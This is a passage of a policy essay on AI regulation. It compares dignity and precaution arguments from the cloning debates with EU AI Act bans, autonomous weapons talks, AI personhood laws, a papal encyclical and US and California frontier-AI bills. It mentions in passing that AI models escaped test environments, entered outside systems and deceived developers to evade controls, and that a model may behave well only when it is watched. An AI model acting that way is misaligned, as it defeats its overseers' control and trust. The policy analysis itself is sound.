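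*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Moravec's robot industries and Kaczynski's tiny elite were early versions of this fear, but the philosophers of enhancement mostly worried about the people who bought the technology and seldom about the companies that sold it. Fukuyama came closest in 2001, when he insisted that the democratic political community, not scientists or drug companies, should control the pace of technology. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) makes the same demand about AI, saying the future is too important to leave to a few "tech masters".

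The debates also assumed that governments would have time to legislate before the public had anything to lose. That was true of cloning, which nobody was using when governments banned it. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no major government had a law in force written for general-purpose AI. Well over a billion people now use such systems, so a legislator who restricts them takes something away from voters. Fukuyama faced a smaller version of this problem in 2001, when an audience member asked how a government could restrict medicine that extends life. He thought longer lives might be bad for society, but he admitted he knew of no politically viable way to argue for shorter ones.

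The participants also did not have to regulate anything as general as a large AI model. Enhancement covers many techniques, but a law against heritable change can forbid one act, starting a pregnancy with an altered embryo. AI has no comparable act. The same model can draft a letter, tutor a child, find a flaw in a bank's software and help design the next model, and its developer may release it without knowing everything it can do. Therapy was already hard to distinguish from enhancement for a drug with two or three uses. Regulating AI by purpose would require monitoring how each model is used in millions of offices and homes, while regulating the model itself would restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

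Perhaps the strangest omission from the enhancement debates is that nobody expected developers to warn of catastrophe. People who wanted to clone or edit babies generally said it would be safe, and their critics said it would not. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it. Hyams quotes a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 as saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

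Some commentators suspect that such warnings are advertising, or an attempt to get rules that only large companies can meet. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Sam Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Soares told the Carnegie Endowment that his institute was older than the companies. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more.

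This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and that people outside companies share it. It does not show that the rules a company proposes are the right ones, since sincere people can still prefer rules that suit their business.

Paul Berg's group had also warned about its own work in 1974, but it stopped the experiments before discussing the risk. The AI companies have mostly kept building, partly because of competition. The Financial Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* says that Anthropic may want to slow down but cannot control what its competitors do. Legislators in the cloning debate could side with nearly all scientists against a few mavericks, whereas many of the people they would have to restrain in AI are also the experts warning them about the danger.

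## Human dignity in AI rules, 2017 to 2026

The word "dignity" has moved easily from cloning rules to AI rules, although AI is harder to legislate for. It appears in the European Union's AI Act, a Council of Europe treaty and a UNESCO recommendation. As in the cloning texts, it can support a ban that overrides people's consent or a ban that protects it. Sometimes it appears alongside privacy or consumer law that would have led to much the same rule without it.

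### Manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, begins with 180 recitals. These numbered paragraphs explain the law and guide judges but impose no duties. Recital 28 lists respect for human dignity among the reasons for banning certain uses of AI, but the original bans, in Article 5, do not mention dignity.

A reason in a recital can still matter in court. If a company challenges a ban as an excessive limit on its freedom to do business, the EU must show that its reason was good enough. Dignity is a very strong reason, because it is inviolable under the first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice let the city of Bonn keep its ban on a laser game in which customers paid to pretend to shoot each other. The players had all consented, so this was dignity as constraint, much like the French ruling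 on dwarf-throwing. EU lawmakers could therefore have used dignity to forbid uses of AI that people accept, but they rarely did.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids AI systems that distort people's behaviour by subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act borrows some of its wording from EU consumer law, which has forbidden traders to deceive customers into decisions since 2005. The new ban also covers people who sell nothing, such as a sect whose chatbot talks lonely users into hurting themselves. But the Act allows a chatbot to trick a woman into eating more vegetables, although this bypasses her judgment too. The requirement of harm makes the ban look more like fraud law than a defence of dignity.

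The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or personality. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. For example, a town could not refuse a family a nursery place because the parents kept returning library books late. Recital 31 cites dignity and non-discrimination here.

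Privacy law would have prohibited much of the social scoring that the AI Act bans. EU data protection law already restricts the use of information for purposes unrelated to the one it was collected for. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined public records to flag people likely to commit benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life. The Act goes further in one respect, because its ban on social scoring has no exception for consent, whereas data protection law often lets people agree to a use of their data. The lack of an exception is a small element of dignity as constraint, though one could also defend it by saying that poor people often agree to such schemes because they have no real choice.

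Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The recital on this ban cites the weak scientific basis for inferring emotions, the risk of discrimination and the unequal power between employers and staff. It does not mention dignity. Data protection law was already moving in the same direction. In 2022 Hungary's privacy regulator fined a bank that had used software to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls.

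The ban would apply even to a perfectly accurate system, so weak science cannot be the only reason for it. But human dignity does not easily explain its limits. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards as well, but the final law dropped that part. If having a machine read people's feelings degrades them, it surely degrades a refugee at a border at least as much as a clerk in an office. A shop may also still read its customers' emotions if it tells them and meets the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

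### The ban on nudification apps

Dignity matters more to the newest ban, which covers apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed on the ban after global outrage over images that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had made of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, together with a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

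The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cite the danger to victims' "human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life". Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, said in Parliament's *AI Act* press release that the apps exist for "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, overwhelmingly women.

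A company breaks the rule if it markets a system meant to produce such images, or if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces them and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this, such as filters or training the model to refuse. Developing a model that can make the images remains legal. A business or other organisation that uses a system breaks the rule only if it intends to make them. The ban covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexual activity. It does not cover cartoons, or nudes of people who do not exist.

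It also excludes images that the person has explicitly agreed to. An actor may approve a digital nude scene, and a patient may accept a medical simulation of her own body. This is dignity as empowerment, because the person's consent removes the objection completely.

Other laws already covered much of the harm. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make sharing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime. The United States made publishing them a federal crime in 2025, and Britain legislated against creating them that year. Neither country's law relied on the word "dignity", just as Britain had banned cloned babies without it. The EU added a duty on the company that supplies the tool, which is useful when the person who made an image is anonymous or a minor.

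But it is hard to say what the wrong is without something like dignity. Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a colleague, labels it as fake and shows it to nobody. He has deceived no one, the picture reveals no fact about her body, and she may never find out and be distressed. Most people would still say that he has wronged her by using her likeness for sex without asking. A lawyer could call this a breach of her right to control her own image, and German courts derive that kind of right partly from the constitution's guarantee of dignity. Ruth Macklin could reasonably say that respect for autonomy covers the case, but under either name the idea helps explain why the act is wrong.

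When an image shows an invented child, no identifiable person could consent or object, so privacy law has little to offer. The AI Act's recitals cite a grave risk to human dignity and the risk that such material will normalise violence against children. This is the closest the Act comes to dignity as constraint. But EU criminal law has covered realistic images of children who do not exist since 2011, and the fear of encouraging abuse would be enough on its own to justify the ban.

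Banning nudifier apps was an easy decision for legislators because hardly anyone was willing to defend the apps in public. The early laws against cloning babies were similar in that respect, but the nudifier ban restricts something that large numbers of people were actually doing.

### The UNESCO recommendation and the European convention

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It puts human rights and dignity first in its list of values and concludes that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, that people should not as a rule leave life-and-death decisions to machines, and that AI systems should not become legal persons.

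The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, would bind the states that ratify it. Unusually, it puts dignity in an operative article. Article 7 requires each state to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of an AI system. The explanatory report warns against reducing people to data points and against making machines seem human in ways that undermine dignity. But the convention exempts national security and does not forbid any particular use of AI. Each state has to consider for itself whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, and it can choose how to apply the principles to private companies.

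The Council of Europe had been much stricter about cloning and heritable genome editing, where its drafters could name an act that governments were willing to give up. The drafters of the AI convention had no such act, and they also wanted signatures from countries outside Europe, including the United States, which signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, and it still didn't have them a year after it opened for signature. A government that already has human rights law could ratify it and change very little.

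### Whether a machine may decide to kill

The clearest case for dignity as constraint in AI concerns war. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to halt work on weapons that select and attack people without human intervention. He had doubts about safety and responsibility, but he also thought such killing might be wrong even if the weapons worked. He and others who took up the argument reasoned roughly like this:

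1. Someone who takes a life, even lawfully, owes it to the victim to consider whether this person has to die.
2. Considering it requires some grasp of what death means and the ability to hold back.
3. A machine compares sensor readings with a target profile, and has neither.
4. So a machine that kills a soldier treats him like an object, which wrongs him however accurate it is.

Much ordinary warfare fails the same standard. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the men in it, and soldiers who do see their victims sometimes kill out of hatred. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than people. If autonomous weapons would kill ten civilians where soldiers would kill fifteen, following the dignity argument seems to mean accepting five more deaths so that a human can make the decision.

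A defender of the objection can reply that the gunner at least decided to fire on that trench that morning and can be held responsible for it. If a commander releases a swarm of drones over a province for a week, nobody decides on any particular attack. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the objection a matter of degree. It supports limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search for targets on its own, but gives no reason to object to a missile that picks out one tank in a field the commander has just looked at.

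The draft rules contain limits of that kind, but for a different reason. A UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as incendiary weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would restrict the duration, area and number of attacks so that people can anticipate and control the effects. The draft does not contain the word "dignity". It includes the phrase "due regard for ethical considerations" and an old formula from the laws of war about the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Its main prohibition covers weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which states must already follow. A weapon that targeted soldiers and complied with that law would be allowed.

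Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. The Red Cross also wanted that ban. Its proposed wording covers any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the same phrase the 1997 treaty against landmines uses to describe a mine.

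The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) put ethical considerations first in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions ethical concerns only in passing and relies on legal risk. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It adds that police forces and armed groups would eventually get hold of the weapons. These arguments are more likely to persuade a general, who has to obey the law of war whatever he thinks of dignity, but better sensors could weaken them.

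In early September the draft still required that a human be able to assess ethical as well as legal considerations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that passage, but the final report dropped the reference to ethics. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, which also removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and explainable. The report still stated the need for human control and judgment.

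The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists the level of support in its title. Russia and the United States held that existing law was enough, as ThePrint had reported in March. The members decide by consensus, so one objection could block negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a campaigner's account of the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, the text said that states would "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that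 they have until 2028 to do so.

The UN's cloning talks also ended in a nonbinding text, but there the states that wanted the strictest ban had refused to accept a narrower one. Here the supporters of a treaty conceded nearly everything and still got nothing binding. They could write a treaty without the military powers, as the opponents of landmines did. That example has become less encouraging since 2025, when five European countries on or near Russia's border decided to leave the landmine treaty because they thought they might need the mines.

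### Laws against AI personhood

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether the most advanced robots might one day be "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. The next year, more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected in an open letter. They argued, among other things, that a legal status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, including a right to dignity. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

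Idaho passed a statute ruling out legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers. It would also make human beings responsible for harm the systems cause.

These laws have the form of dignity as constraint, since they withhold legal personhood from a machine even if its owner and everyone who deals with it would like it to have that status. Legal personhood is largely a device for deciding who can own things, sign contracts and be sued. The law has treated companies as persons for centuries, though nobody thinks a company has dignity. This weakens the obvious justification for these laws, which is that personhood belongs to human beings.

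Responsibility is a better justification for denying AI legal personhood. A company could put its riskiest work in the name of an AI with no money, leaving victims with nobody worth suing. The worry has some basis. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already let someone set up a firm with no human members and leave software in charge of it. Still, a state that cared only about compensation could require every AI person to carry insurance. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah refuse AI personhood outright, so concern about compensation doesn't fully explain their laws.

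All three statutes list AI together with things like animals, land or water, and they followed campaigns to win legal rights for rivers and lakes, which suggests that legislators were not thinking mainly about machines. The laws have not harmed anyone so far, because no state had been about to grant a chatbot legal personhood. If researchers found good evidence that some AI could suffer, a legislature could protect it without repealing these laws, as it protects dogs from cruelty without making them legal persons.

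### *Magnifica humanitas*

The fullest recent statement of the dignity argument about AI is Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching titled *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent humanity"). He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's letter on the treatment of industrial workers, and published it on 25 May. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) puts it at 43,000 words and summarises its central claim as being that AI can be useful but is never neutral, because every system carries the values of those who design, pay for, train and use it.

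The argument that matters here runs as follows:

1. A person's worth is a gift from God and does not depend on what the person can do.
2. So a machine that outperforms people at every task takes nothing from their worth, and nobody should rank people by their performance or their data.
3. Transhumanists are wrong to treat human limits as defects to be engineered away, because people learn to love and to understand each other partly through weakness and loss.
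4. Alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend, is not enough if a small number of people choose the aims.
5. Societies therefore need a politics that can slow the technology down when it outruns their ability to judge it.

The first step avoids a problem with Francis Fukuyama's Factor X, which is that a machine that acquired the human qualities in it would seem to have a claim to equal rights. Allen Buchanan's threshold, the ability to give and respond to reasons, does not easily include newborns or people with severe brain damage. The pope's view includes both groups. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández said at the launch that every human being has infinite dignity.

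The drawback is that the premise is theological. A secular reader can accept that all human beings have equal worth whatever their abilities, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does without mentioning God. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that the people who worked on the philosophy behind it could agree on the rights provided nobody asked them why. That sort of agreement has worked well enough for human beings, but it helps less with machines, because someone who has no account of why people matter cannot easily explain why an AI could not matter in the same way.

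Leo's criticism of transhumanism is close to Michael Sandel's argument about life as a gift. Leo writes of lessons "etched like scars" in human memory. It is hard to tell from either argument which limits people should keep. Grief may teach compassion, but few people would refuse a cure for dementia for that reason, and the Church itself treats illness in its many hospitals.

Leo's discussion of the power of employers, armies and the few companies that own the data and the computers was newer. The encyclical also makes a good point about alignment that does not depend on theology. If a company made an AI that did exactly what the company wanted, everyone else would still have to ask whether the company wanted the right things. Technical alignment is still necessary, because a system that does not do what its makers intend cannot be made to serve the public either.

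The industry responded more warmly than one might expect. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the launch that ambition, competition and the need for money influence the people who build AI. "We need moral voices that the incentives cannot bend," he added. He conceded much of the pope's fourth step, since his remarks imply that developers should not be trusted to choose the aims alone. Although he praised the industry's critics, he did not commit Anthropic to anything.

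Transhumanists can answer with an argument from the debates of twenty years ago. Nick Bostrom, who thought enhancement could increase dignity as a quality, also accepted that everyone has equal moral status. He could therefore agree with the pope's first two steps and still reject the third. Those who share Macklin's view would ask what the word "dignity" adds to an encyclical whose practical complaints are about unequal power, lost jobs and war.

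Dan Rober, who teaches Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University, told Axios that observers should watch whether Leo's language would start to shape debates on regulation. The weapons talks were an early chance for it to do so. The encyclical states that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable", and the pope urged governments to act quickly. Over the following six months, diplomats removed ethics from the draft, and no law has yet taken its content from the encyclical.

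### The test applied to AI rules

The four-part test needs a small change for AI, because many of the harms are invasions of privacy, deception or unfair treatment rather than physical injury. To meet the third condition, a rule must now forbid something that ordinary laws against all these harms would allow.

| Rule | Is dignity in the text? | Reasons its sponsors relied on | Does it forbid more than ordinary laws would? | Has it lasted under pressure? |
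|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | In a recital | Free choice and harm | A little | Yes, so far |
| EU ban on social scoring | In a recital | Equality, privacy and dignity | A little, since consent is no defence | Yes, so far |
| EU ban on emotion recognition at work and school | Only in the general recital | Weak science and unequal power | Yes, since it covers accurate systems | Yes, so far |
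| EU ban on nudification | In a recital | Degradation, consent and abuse of women | Yes, since it makes the supplier responsible | Too new |
| European convention on AI | In an article | Human rights | No, since it names no forbidden use | Not yet tested |
| UN experts' report on weapons | No | Dignity for campaigners, the law of war for most others | Hardly | No, since states removed the reference to ethics |
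| State laws on personhood | No | Human status, responsibility and opposition to rights for nature | Yes | Not yet tested |

The EU's earlier bans have survived one attempt to lighten the Act. The amendment of July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and others until August 2028, a delay that EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticizes, but it added to the list of bans. This is some evidence that the bans have firm support, but it may also show that they cost companies little, because few large companies make money from social scoring or from watching pupils' faces, whereas the postponed duties would have applied to ordinary products for hiring, lending and medicine.

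Emotion recognition at work is likely to be the first real test of the dignity argument. The objection in the recital that the science is unreliable will weaken if the systems improve, and employers who run call centres or lorry fleets will then have a reason to ask for a change. If the EU still bars managers from using an accurate system to find out which staff are unhappy, it will have to defend the ban by arguing that employers have no right to know some things about their workers.

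## Precaution in AI rules, 2015 to 2026

Precaution is the main argument for restricting AI models themselves, while dignity has shaped a few rules about how people may use AI. In about ten years, precautionary proposals have gone from nonbinding open letters to bills that would impose prison sentences.

The proposals differ mostly in who has to prove what. A disclosure rule requires a company to publish how it handles danger, but nobody has to prove that the model is safe. A testing rule requires the company or an outsider to look for danger. It often lets the government stop a release if officials can show that the danger is serious, so the company gets the benefit of the doubt. Under licensing, the company needs permission first, and doubt counts against it, as it does with a new medicine. A moratorium or a ban stops everyone at once.

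### From principles to a prohibition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial in an open letter, but did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar, where the molecular biologists had met in 1975, and published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. One is that people should plan for catastrophic risks with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and it assumes that somebody can estimate the impact. Another is that systems that improve themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures".

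Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, signed the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which required nothing specific of them. Unlike the containment rules that biologists agreed on at Asilomar in 1975, the principles did not set requirements for particular experiments, and it would have been hard to tell when someone had broken one.

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published a much more specific letter. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter said companies should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". This was the strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the letter did not say who had to be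 confident, or what should happen if nobody was after six months.

More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. No leading laboratory announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This "prohibition" is a moratorium, because the statement sets conditions for ending it. The gene-editing summit of December 2015 had set almost the same two conditions for edited babies.

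The first condition is harder to meet for AI than for gene editing. Researchers can test gene editing on monkeys and on embryos that nobody will implant. AI researchers can study weaker models, but a model that behaves well when people can catch its mistakes may not behave well when they can't. The President's Council on Bioethics had raised a similar difficulty about cloning. Supporters of the statement can fairly answer that if no safe experiment exists, that is a reason to wait. But the wait might then never end, and the signers disagreed about whether that would be bad.

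### California's two bills

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious attempt to write precaution about advanced AI into American law. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

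Under SB 1047, a company would have judged its own model, and California's attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the judgment was unreasonable. If the evidence was unclear, the model would probably have stayed on the market. The bill did not require permission to innovate, although opponents often described it as if it did.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost when smaller ones might be as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on better evidence of what the models could do. His objection about size was reasonable, but in 2024 the companies held most of the evidence he wanted, and no law made them share it.

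Wiener's next bill, SB 53, addressed that problem and left out most of the rest. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

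SB 53 is a disclosure law, so a company can comply by honestly publishing a weak framework and following it, but not if it misreports its tests. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that both state laws list a model deceiving its developer to escape controls as a reportable incident, but a federal draft of June 2026 does not.

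### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. Since August 2025, anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, one that could spread widely through the economy or society. The company can try to rebut the presumption but must supply the arguments itself. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

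But the company doesn't need permission to release the model. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Although the company must show that it has looked for danger, the Commission has to find a reason before it can intervene.

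The Act's text is stricter about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to diagnose disease. A supplier must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, although in many cases the supplier does the checking itself. The amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties. They had been due to begin that August, but the technical standards for the checks were late.

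Companies welcomed the delay and campaigners resented it. It also exposes a practical weakness in strong precaution. A rule that requires developers to prove safety needs someone to define what counts as proof. Without that definition, a government can either block all the products or allow them all. The EU allowed them. The 2002 draft treaty against altering the human species also lacked a definition of proof, but its default was to forbid.

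### A voluntary framework and two missing models

In the United States, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and an analysis in Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

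*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported that the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers. The controls, which the Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic federal ban", stopped foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Both models returned on 1 July.

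Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first give its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reported that the company did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation said in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had confirmed its earlier prediction that the voluntary programme would amount to compulsory advance approval.

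In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it "voluntary" in name only. Companies may formally decline to join the US testing programme, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will probably wait for approval, as it would under a licensing system.

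It is licensing, but without the most useful part, a published standard for approval. A drug company knows roughly what trials it must run, but nobody knows what an AI developer must prove to satisfy the White House. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months over military use of its models. The danger may have been the only reason for the withdrawal, but without a published standard nobody outside the government could check. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the wider policy as case-by-case intervention by an administration that says AI should not be regulated.

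In October the White House took a more formal step and announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### What changed in Congress

An earlier bill by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed a federal testing programme to supply "empirical data" so that legislators could decide later what to regulate, but it did not pass.

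In the summer of 2026, several companies admitted that their models had entered outside systems during tests, and sponsors of nearly every later bill cited these incidents. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, mentioned one in a July statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte backing the FRONTIER Act. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called for independent monitors inside the companies. Legislators could now point to actual incidents, whereas supporters of SB 1047 had to argue from forecasts. Still, nobody had died, and the harm was far below what any of the bills call catastrophic.

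Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. Two days after that report, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders, asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and that states remain free to go further.

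By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, the industry's term for the most capable models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws, but the bills differ on the burden of proof.

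The FRONTIER Act would require the least of developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. A developer that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to write a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

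Under the bill, precautions are adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Cass Sunstein would approve, since this test weighs benefits as well as risks. But it also means the more good a company expects from a model, the more danger it may accept on everyone else's behalf. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would want a different test.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could stop the company from developing the model, releasing it or using it internally. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only with a new finding. If the company challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would probably have made another sudden withdrawal like the one in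 June harder. The July version also stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and reporting, but Trahan's revised version does not. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The licensing bill would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without approval, and independent organisations would do the checking.

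The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also have to pay when a model did something unintended that harmed a third party.

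That last provision leaves the victim of an accident with much less to prove, because the company is liable for unintended actions even if it was not careless. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim has to show carelessness, which is very hard when even the company cannot fully explain what its model did.

Suppose expert testers spend a month with a new model and cannot agree whether it would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under SB 53, the company publishes its assessment and may release the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to find a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a judge might well reject that finding because the experts disagree. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could withhold approval until the company had better evidence. The outcome under the SAFE AI Act would depend on standards that nobody has written. Most real disputes will probably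 resemble this one, so the burden of proof could matter more than the size of the fines.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary's emergency powers would apply almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem. Several generations of models could appear in the meantime.

### Two bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced their bill on 3 September, and they published it three weeks later. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) explains in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to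 ban artificial superintelligence* that anyone deploying an advanced system would then need federal approval. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

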